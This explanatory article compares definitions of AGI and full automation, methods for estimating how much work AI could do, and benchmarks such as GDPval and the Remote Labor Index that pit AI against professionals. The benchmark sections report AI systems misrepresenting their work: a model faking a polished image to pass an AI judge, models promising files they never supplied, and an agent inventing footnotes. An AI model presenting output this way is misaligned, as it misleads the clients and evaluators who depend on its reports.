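# When machines could do most economically valuable tasks better and cheaper than people

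## What it means for machines to do most tasks better and cheaper

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some paid work, such as fixing faulty software and processing office documents. A long-standing forecast is that AI, with or without robots, will one day do most paid work better and more cheaply than people. Researchers and companies use several names for this prospect, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour. Their definitions differ in how much work a machine must do, how well and how cheaply it must do it, and whether the work includes driving and plumbing as well as writing and calculating, so a system could meet one definition long before it met another.

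### Tasks, occupations and O*NET

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as reviewing a contract. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine can take over several of a paralegal's tasks while the paralegal keeps the job.

Researchers who need a list of tasks usually use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) describes it as the most widely used source for studying work at the level of tasks. As of the August 2026 release, O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each belonging to a single occupation. Workers and occupational experts rate the tasks on importance, relevance and frequency. O*NET labels a task "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale, and "supplemental" otherwise.

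O*NET's *task_ratings* table has no columns for hours or wages, which matters for any claim about "most" work. It records frequency in bands that run from yearly or less up to hourly, according to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), but a task performed every hour might take one minute or fifty. Estimating how much working time or pay a task accounts for therefore requires other data or an assumption.

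### Automation, augmentation and adoption

Automation means a machine does a task without a person, while augmentation means it helps a person do the task. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to conversations with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. It classes a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and as augmentation if the user is learning, refining a draft over several rounds or getting feedback.

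The same task often involves automation in some Claude conversations and augmentation in others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels each task by whichever mode is more common. Setting and grading tests is labeled automation, by 62% to 36%, and giving road information to motorists is labeled augmentation, by 56% to 39%. Another task is labeled augmentation by only 48.23% to 47.87%, so the label alone can hide an almost even split. Even an "automated" conversation starts with a person deciding what to ask for, so automation in this sense is a weaker condition than a machine working unaided.

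Whether a machine could do a task at the required quality and cost (feasibility) is separate from whether people actually use it for that task (adoption). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) names regulation, social norms and slow integration as reasons why a capable system might go unused. Adoption can also occur without feasibility, since people use AI for tasks that it performs worse than a professional would.

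Studies of AI and jobs often measure exposure, a looser standard than feasibility that counts a task if AI is judged able to do it or substantially speed it up. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in principle do, from observed exposure, the share that users already do with Claude. Neither measures whether the machine is better or cheaper than the worker.

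### Five thresholds side by side

The best-known wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that merely assists. The charter doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", which humans the systems must outperform, or how much the systems may cost to run. It also doesn't mention physical work, although building houses is economically valuable. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), kept AGI in the company's mission but did not define it.

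Other uses of the term AGI differ even more widely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition that covers systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR also describes a Google DeepMind scale that runs from matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks to outperforming every skilled person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, without reference to paid work or cost, so a system could meet that standard even if it were too expensive to use.

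Two stricter thresholds come from surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude aspects of work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Physical work counts, and respondents had to consider truck drivers and surgeons just before the FAOL question.

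If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, achieving HLMI should mean achieving FAOL, or nearly so. Yet respondents expect FAOL decades later, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The order and wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. Respondents may also think of an occupation as more than its listed tasks, for instance because someone has to notice which task needs doing next.

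The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI with numerical thresholds, which OpenAI's definition lacks. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, someone better than nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The computing it uses to do the work (its inference cost) may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. A footnote in the article paraphrases this as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The paraphrase raises the human standard, replaces 90% with "the vast majority" and omits the cost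 limit. Definitions of AGI often change in ways like this as people repeat them.

Karger and colleagues wrote a rule for judging individual capabilities instead of defining AGI. They count a capability as achieved only if some existing system can perform it inexpensively and reliably. "Inexpensively" means the computing costs no more than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional. "Reliably" typically means at least as reliably as people who do the task for a living. They apply the rule to scenarios ranging from research and creative work to household and factory robots.

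| Threshold | How much work | Quality | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, 2018 charter | "Most" economically valuable work, with no figure | Better than humans, group unspecified | No test | Not mentioned |
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Below human workers | Included |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Below human workers | Included |
| AGI, LEAP panel | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times human labour | Excluded |
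| Capability rule, 2026 scenarios | No share; one capability at a time | Typically at least as reliable as professionals | Computing no dearer than a 2025 professional's salary | Included |

The LEAP threshold in this table must be met in every office occupation, so it depends on the one where machines do worst. If machines could do 99% of the tasks in all office occupations except one, and 85% in that one, the threshold would remain unmet. OpenAI's "most" is closer to an average, and machines could satisfy it even if they couldn't do the work of whole occupations.

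The cost tests differ just as much. Suppose a job takes a professional eight hours at $50 an hour, for a total of $400. Under HLMI, the machine must cost less than $400. Under the LEAP definition, it may cost up to $2,000, so a system could qualify as AGI even if no employer had a financial reason to prefer it. The limit in Karger and colleagues' definition appears to be $400, since their summary refers to doing the work as inexpensively as humans do today. However, their detailed wording refers to a professional "using the same amount of time". Read literally, that would allow only $50 for a machine that finished in one hour. Their rule also counts only computing costs, which is a reasonable approximation for a legal memo but a poor one for a robot, because it leaves out the cost of the arms and motors.

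Deciding which work counts as non-physical takes judgement. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* used a language model to select tasks that workers can complete on a computer. The model sometimes excluded occupations such as nursing that other research treats as exposed to AI, so the researchers manually exempted 427 occupations from the filter. The final set contained 10,131 of 18,796 tasks. Forecasters answering the LEAP question have to make similar decisions without a list. The outcome also depends on judgement, since it is decided by whether more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists rather than by a measurement.

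### Ways of counting "most"

Even with quality and cost settled, "most tasks" has no single meaning. The share of work that machines can do is a weighted average:

share = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here a is 1 if machines can do a task to the required standard and 0 otherwise, and w is the task's weight. Setting every w to 1 counts all tasks equally. Setting w to the hours people spend on a task weights tasks by working time, and multiplying those hours by hourly pay weights them by wages.

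The share of work that machines can do may differ depending on whether we count tasks or workers. Suppose an office has a clerk with six tasks and two advisers who share four others. If machines can do everything the clerk does and nothing the advisers do, they can do six of the ten tasks but the work of only one of the three workers.

| | Tasks | Hours a week | Hourly pay | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
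| Clerk | 6 | 40 | $18 | $720 |
| Two advisers together | 4 | 60 | $28 | $1,680 |
| Whole office | 10 | 100 | | $2,400 |

Machines can do 60% of the listed tasks, which take up 40% of the hours and earn 30% of the wages. They can therefore do most of this office's work by number of tasks, but not by hours or wages. If they could do the advisers' tasks instead, they could do 40% of the tasks, which take up 60% of the hours and earn 70% of the wages. Machines won't necessarily start with the lower-paid work. Appel and colleagues find that the tasks people bring to Claude tend to require more education than tasks in the economy at large.

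Weights can also reflect how important a task is within a job, and the value of *a* can be a success rate (the share of attempts that meet the quality standard) instead of a yes or no. Appel and colleagues make both adjustments when they estimate how much of each occupation Claude can perform. If machines succeeded in 80% of attempts at each of the clerk's six tasks, the task count for the office would fall from 60% to 48%, and the machines' share would no longer be "most" by any count.

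Work also changes, so a forecaster must choose whether to freeze the basket of tasks at today's work or let it grow. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) records new "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations in the August 2026 release, and *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists an earlier release that added tasks involving drones to 55 occupations. Suppose the clerk hands over all six tasks to machines and takes on three new ones that machines cannot do. Machines then do 60% of the tasks on the old list but only 46% (6 of 13) on the new one.

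If the hours are updated, the count would show no automation at all, because people spend no time on the clerk's old tasks once machines do them, and those tasks would get a weight of zero. A frozen basket of tasks avoids this but ignores any new work people find. The LEAP definition fixes human performance at its 2025 level, and Karger and colleagues fix the salary in the same year, but neither fully settles which tasks belong in the basket. HLMI has no base year, and "every task" could be read to include work that does not exist yet.

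### From a capability to a date

The date by which most tasks are automated depends on how many of four conditions a task must meet to count. AI must first be able to attempt the task, then do it well enough, then do it at an acceptable cost, and finally an employer or customer must choose to use it. In the invented office, AI might be able to attempt eight of the ten tasks, match the staff on seven and cost less than the staff on six, while the owner has handed over three. The automated share is then 80%, 70%, 60% or 30%, depending on how many conditions are required.

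The thresholds cover different numbers of tasks. Exposure studies cover the eight tasks. OpenAI's charter has no cost test, so it covers the seven, while HLMI, FAOL and the rule of Karger and colleagues cover the six. The LEAP definition allows up to five times the human cost, which places it between the charter and HLMI on price. Only data on actual use cover the three. The numbers also change for different reasons. Better models raise the quality of results, cheaper computing lowers the cost, and the owner's decision may have to wait for a regulator, a client or the end of a software contract. Karger and colleagues observe that any forecast of AI's economic effects is necessarily a forecast of both what AI systems will be able to do and how the technology will spread. Two forecasters who fully agree about what the machines will be able to do can therefore name dates decades apart.

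## How many work tasks AI could reach

Researchers usually estimate the share of work open to machines by taking a list of tasks, typically from O*NET, and rating whether a machine could do each task or speed it up. They then weight each task and add up the weighted ratings, first within each occupation and then across occupations, so that occupations with many workers count for more.

The last step can produce two kinds of headline figure. One is an average, such as the share of all tasks that AI could reach. The other is the share of workers whose occupation passes some threshold, and it can jump when the ratings barely change. If the threshold were half of an occupation's tasks, for example, a rise from 49% to 51% in every occupation would take this figure from 0% to 100% of workers.

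### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known estimate of how many US jobs computers and robots could take over comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which rated whole occupations. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to read O*NET's task lists and job descriptions for 70 occupations. They labeled an occupation 1 if the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They picked occupations whose label they felt sure about.

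To cover the rest, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET variables that describe what an occupation demands. Three concern perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity, and four concern social skills such as negotiation and caring for others. They expected all these areas to remain hard for machines. A statistical classifier learned how the nine variables related to the 70 labels, then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations with a probability of at least 0.7, which Frey and Osborne called high-risk, employed 47% of US workers. They thought machines might be able to take over these occupations in "perhaps a decade or two", but did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, since that would also depend on wages, equipment prices, regulation and public resistance.

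The classifier, trained on half of the labels and tested on the other half, scored about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, doubt the expert judgments behind Frey and Osborne's estimate. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O*NET lists interviewing staff and interpreting an organisation's performance among their tasks. The experts also assumed that the necessary data would be available, although gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland found that occupations needing more manual dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation, even though Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as an obstacle. The share of workers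 in high-risk occupations also depends heavily on the cut-off. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the share to about 64%, and raising it to 0.9 reduces the share to 31%.

### Ratings within jobs and the 9% figure

People with the same job title often do different work, and many high-risk occupations include tasks that are hard to automate. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) found that accounting for this variety reduced the estimated share of US jobs at risk from 38% to 9%. The same economists' 2016 paper, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, applied a task-based approach to 21 countries and also found an average of 9%, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria.

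The 9% estimate builds on the work behind the 47% estimate. Coelli and Borland explain that Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and estimated how they related to the tasks that workers reported in an international skills survey. They then used that relationship to give each worker a separate probability. Any mistakes in the 70 original labels could therefore carry over to the 9% estimate.

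Coelli and Borland also question whether differences between workers explain the drop. The survey data sorted occupations into only 39 broad groups, which hides differences within each group. If two equally large occupations in one group have automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35, both would be estimated at about 0.65 and neither would count as high-risk, regardless of which tasks individual workers do. The 47% is probably too high as an estimate of fully automatable jobs, but the broad grouping means the 9% may well be too low.

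Seven years after publication, Frey defended the 2013 study, telling the New Statesman that it was still "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

If the risk scores measured real risk, high-risk occupations should at least have grown more slowly than others. Coelli and Borland found that US employment grew by about 7.4% in Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations between 2013 and 2018 and by 10.9% in the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. The number of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, nearly doubled. The full set of probabilities predicted somewhat better which occupations would grow, but it added almost nothing once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether an occupation consisted mainly of routine work, a distinction economists had used for years.

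The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had its own estimate that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation. According to the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half between 2012 and 2019. The few occupations that shrank had all started at high risk. Yet food preparation assistants, the riskiest occupation, had the second-fastest growth.

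*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares Frey and Osborne's scores with US employment data for 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and low-risk occupations did better than either. Changes in individual occupations varied widely. The number of telemarketers fell by 51%, while the number of fashion and other models rose by 131%. If models are excluded, the average fall in high-risk occupations is also about 6%. The comparison covers only 70 occupations, taken from the two ends of a ranking by how useful Microsoft's AI assistant is for the work, so it is weak evidence about the labour market as a whole.

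Risk scores have helped somewhat to predict which occupations will do relatively badly, but very little to predict how many jobs will disappear. But employment data can't show whether machines could have done the work, because employment also depends on adoption and on demand, which can grow faster than machines take over tasks.

### Exposure to language models

Frey and Osborne found that well-paid and highly educated workers were the least at risk. Ten years later, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) found that higher-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. It used the same O*NET database but considered a different technology, large language models, and used a lower threshold than full automation. Creative work, which Frey and Osborne had expected to remain hard to automate for decades, now included some of the easiest tasks to speed up. Broady and colleagues argue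 that all three of the 2013 obstacles have since become smaller.

Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, sorted tasks into three categories:

- **E0, no exposure:** a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a language model in a simple chat window could at least halve the time a person needs, at equal quality.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** the model alone could not do this, but software that someone could build on top of it could.

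"Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The researchers computed three shares, called alpha, beta and zeta, which differ only in how they treat E2. The table gives the average across all tasks, according to human raters and to OpenAI's model GPT-4.

| Measure | What it counts | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 only | 15% | 14% |
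| Beta | E1 plus half of E2 | 31% | 35% |
| Zeta | E1 plus all of E2 | 47% | 56% |

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, has an alpha of 20%, a beta of 40% and a zeta of 60%. Zeta is the only measure by which most of the job is exposed.

The headline figures use beta. By that measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% figure drops to 3% under alpha and rises to as high as 49% under zeta. Most of that range comes from counting software that did not exist when the raters did their work. "Half of tasks" is a loose description of beta, because beta gives each E2 task half weight, so an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks scores 50%.

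AI may speed up an exposed task and still leave a person doing much of it. If a 40-hour job includes 20 hours of exposed tasks and AI halves the time they take, the worker saves 10 hours and has 30 hours of work left. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them. They also did not predict when anyone would build or adopt the software, or consider what it would cost. Economists who use exposure shares to estimate growth have to add assumptions about replacement, timing and cost.

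### Who does the rating

These shares come from raters' judgments, not from timing workers with and without AI. The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew language models well but, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, did not come from a wide range of occupations. A rater who has never worked as a nurse or an insurance adjuster may easily misjudge how much of a task is paperwork.

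GPT-4 and the human raters agreed poorly on which tasks a chatbot could already speed up. Their alpha ratings matched on 81% of tasks, but both put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and random labels in those proportions would match about 75% of the time. The correlation between their alpha ratings was just 0.22. They were fairly consistent about which tasks AI might ever speed up, with zeta ratings that matched on 82% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

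Disagreements tended to involve meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and decisions for which rules or customs call for human judgement. GPT-4's ratings also shifted with the wording of the instructions. The researchers had adjusted that wording to bring its answers closer to human ones, so its agreement with people is not fully independent confirmation.

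### Counting hours instead of tasks

Eloundou and colleagues gave O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They noticed that some results looked odd, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, whose main work is cutting hair.

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimated the hours that O*NET leaves out, for nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations. The time a worker spends on a task each day is

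daily time = times per day × hours each time

The researchers used O*NET's frequency ratings for how often each task is done. To estimate how long each task takes, they asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer to do once, repeated this for every pair of tasks in an occupation, and used the answers to rank the tasks. They then looked for durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour day.

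Many sets of task durations can fit. For example, someone who takes seven phone calls and writes one report in a seven-hour day could spend half an hour on each call and three and a half hours on the report, or 15 minutes on each call and five and a quarter hours on the report. The researchers required a minimum gap between neighbouring tasks in the ranking, and chose the solution with the largest difference between the longest and shortest task. For 64% of occupations, they had to drop part of the ranking because no solution satisfied all the conditions.

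They applied these hours to exposure ratings from an updated version of the 2023 rubric:

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but spend most of their time giving massages. Actuaries have many short tasks dealing with people and a few long ones analysing figures. Across the economy, weighting tasks by the time they take lowers exposure for most occupations and raises it for the most exposed. It also replaces 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed. Travel agents, telemarketers and several kinds of clerk drop out, while economists, statisticians and actuaries enter.

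In a test with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, the computed rankings matched the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker's ranking did. That supports the order of the tasks, but nobody measured the hours themselves, so a figure like 89% is much less certain than it looks. The general point that O*NET's division into core and supplemental tasks is a poor substitute for hours is better supported, because that division explains only 1.3% of the variation in estimated time.

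### Tools an AI can use, and McKinsey's 57%

The E2 category depends on software that raters had to imagine. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) instead matched O*NET tasks to tools that an AI system can operate, such as connections to databases and business programs, by comparing the meaning of their descriptions. A language model then wrote workplace requests and the tool calls needed to fulfil them, producing almost 5,000 scenarios that cover 130 tasks in nine occupations. The index also uses public chat records to measure which tasks people bring to AI.

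The tested model, Kimi-k2.5, made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It did better at following the overall sequence of steps, averaging 4.08 out of 5. If a job needs three calls and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, all three will be right only 22% of the time. The available tools covered at most a third of the kinds of software listed in O*NET, so for some tasks that seem reachable, the model may have no connection to the program workers use.

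The experiment is closer to real work than a rating is, but it is still artificial. Kimi-k2.5 wrote the scenarios, carried them out and simulated the tools' responses, and a language model graded the results. Comparing AI's finished work with that of professionals is a stronger test.

In the McKinsey report *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate that technologies already demonstrated could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US work hours. The estimate includes physical work. They stress that it is not a forecast of job losses and that adoption may take decades. McKinsey is a consultancy that advises companies on automation, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate. Technologies that work in a demonstration may also be too unreliable or expensive for daily use.

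It would be a mistake to read the main estimates as a trend, because each counts something different.

| Estimate | Unit | Standard | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 47% | Workers in high-risk occupations | Machines can do all tasks | Machine learning and mobile robots as of 2013 |
| Arntz and colleagues, 9% | Individual jobs | High risk after allowing for each worker's tasks | Same as Frey and Osborne |
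| Eloundou and colleagues, 47% (zeta) | Tasks | Time at least halved at equal quality | Language models and software built on them |
| Yee and colleagues, 57% | Working hours | Automation technically possible | Software and robots demonstrated by 2025 |

The two 47% figures are unrelated, and the 57% figure does not mean that machines gained ten percentage points in between.

### Jobs as lists of tasks

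All these methods assume that a list of tasks describes a job well enough. Eloundou and colleagues were unsure of this, because lists may omit skills that everyone in an occupation needs but nobody writes down, and because some tasks can't start until others are finished. They wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the lists don't represent how people really work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rely on the same assumption in their time estimates, which assign seven hours of an eight-hour day to listed tasks and leave one for lunch, breaks and everything O*NET missed.

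If the missing work is mostly coordination, or noticing that something has gone wrong, exposure studies will overstate how much of a job AI can reach. But they can also understate it, because the lists describe how people do the work today, and a machine may not need to do it that way. Frey and Osborne give the example of Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. Warehouses were hard for robots to navigate, so Kiva put bar-code stickers on the floor that robots could use to determine their location.

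## Tests that compare AI with paid professionals

Exposure ratings rest on opinions about what AI could do. Researchers can test whether AI does a task better than a person by giving both the same assignment and asking someone qualified to compare the results. In February 2026, the best AI systems matched or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons on one such test but about 4% on another.

### GDPval

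*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of people in 44 US occupations. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) and, within each, chose the mainly computer-based occupations whose workers earn the most in total. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

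Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task includes a written request, the finished product a professional made, and often reference files. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote in a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

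Other professionals from the same occupations graded the work on 220 of the tasks. They ranked two or more unlabeled results, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gave nine verdicts per model on each task. The main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader considered the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

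This rate has risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. In February 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) put the top rate at 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, a leading model it released in September 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026).

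A win-or-tie rate of 50% is slightly below parity, because ties count as successes for the machine. If two equally good professionals did the same tasks and tied on 14% of them, each would win 43% and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60%, tied 14% and lost 26%, so graders preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's.

Two expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The comparisons were also less blind than the researchers wanted, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and other models had recognisable styles. Graders could often have guessed which work was the AI's, so their opinions of AI could have biased their verdicts for or against it.

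Some of the early failures look more like carelessness than inability. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of the PDF files it made contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work and look at its files as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points, but 64% of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they did not fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok also frequently promised files they did not supply.

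Patwardhan and colleagues set out several limits of the test. Every task comes with full instructions, and the model gets one request and returns one set of files. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants before they can start, and the models did worse when the researchers gave them less context in a separate experiment. The test also leaves out physical work and tasks that involve talking to other people, using a company's proprietary software, handling personal data or drawing on extensive unwritten knowledge. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the parts of a job that happen before and after someone writes a document.

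Brand and Burnham also note that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has now passed, such as an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025. A newer model with web access can look up what happened, which the professional could not do, and this problem grows with time.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs GDPval-AA, an adapted version of GDPval. It ranks models without using the professionals' work, so it cannot show how close any of them is to human quality. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on the second edition than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, that gap means the older model's work would win about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, which may explain the newer model's lower score.

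### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, uses projects that freelancers had already completed on the online marketplace Upwork, whereas the GDPval tasks were new assignments modelled on professional work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $630.

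An AI system receives the client's brief and all the input files, then works without help. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

Evaluators agree easily when almost every project fails, so the 94.4% agreement that Scale Labs reports is not directly comparable to GDPval's 71%. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement figure will be more informative now that models pass a larger share.

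At launch, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, equivalent to six projects in 240. Evaluators marked down 45.6% of the failed projects for poor quality, including drawings that looked like a child's, and 35.7% for missing or unfinished parts, such as videos that stopped early. Others had corrupt files or showed a house whose design changed between views. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

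In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best rate of 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the November figures from comparisons that Anthropic published. The top score has grown more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, but it can double only once more because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

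Better models explain only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could also spend $150 per project, while the other models could spend $50. The extra time and software did little for earlier models, since Claude Opus 4.5 had most of both and still scored only about 4%. The critic probably helped more. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results but gives no separate figure for its effect.

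The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the judge until it matched the human pass rate on older models, then applied it to two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, and AI judges are bad at using the same kinds of software as AI workers.

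Even the better results can fall short on close inspection. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's projects from July (an engagement ring, an animated advertisement and a floor plan) and considers none acceptable as finished work. The ring looks convincing at first, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude.

### Epoch AI's attempts to hand over its own work

The research group Epoch AI ran a less formal test on its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems three tasks that Epoch staff had done before. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, and all three failed by his standard, which was whether he would use the result in practice.

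| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Stiff and inaccurate after two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

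The website was the hardest task for a person and would have taken a person several days. The economic model behind it has more than 40 parameters, and the version that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code built gave very different predictions from the original. For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 40 comments, and the revisions fixed some problems but created others. He concluded that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier than correcting it.

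Moving an article takes Ho about two tedious hours. One agent could not copy all the text from Google Docs and began reading the document one screenshot at a time. Another, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho expects slower progress in writing than in programming, partly because programming pays better and partly because AI companies find it hard to measure whether an article is good. He also doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. If AI learned to prepare good questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the staff would contribute by asking follow-up questions during the conversation instead.

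The forecasts for the end of 2026 can be checked in a few weeks, but the even-chance dates all lie between 2027 and 2029. If the three tasks are independent, Ho's probabilities imply a 77% chance that AI fails all of them this year (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90). Three failures are therefore the expected outcome and would be weak evidence of good forecasting. Even one success would be mildly surprising.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded Ho's trial into the Epoch Automation Reports. These cover five kinds of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff wrote a rubric listing what they would check if a colleague had done the work. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, at 65% of the rubric items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over,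 and none of the results was good enough to use without changes. This fits Ho's low probabilities for 2026.

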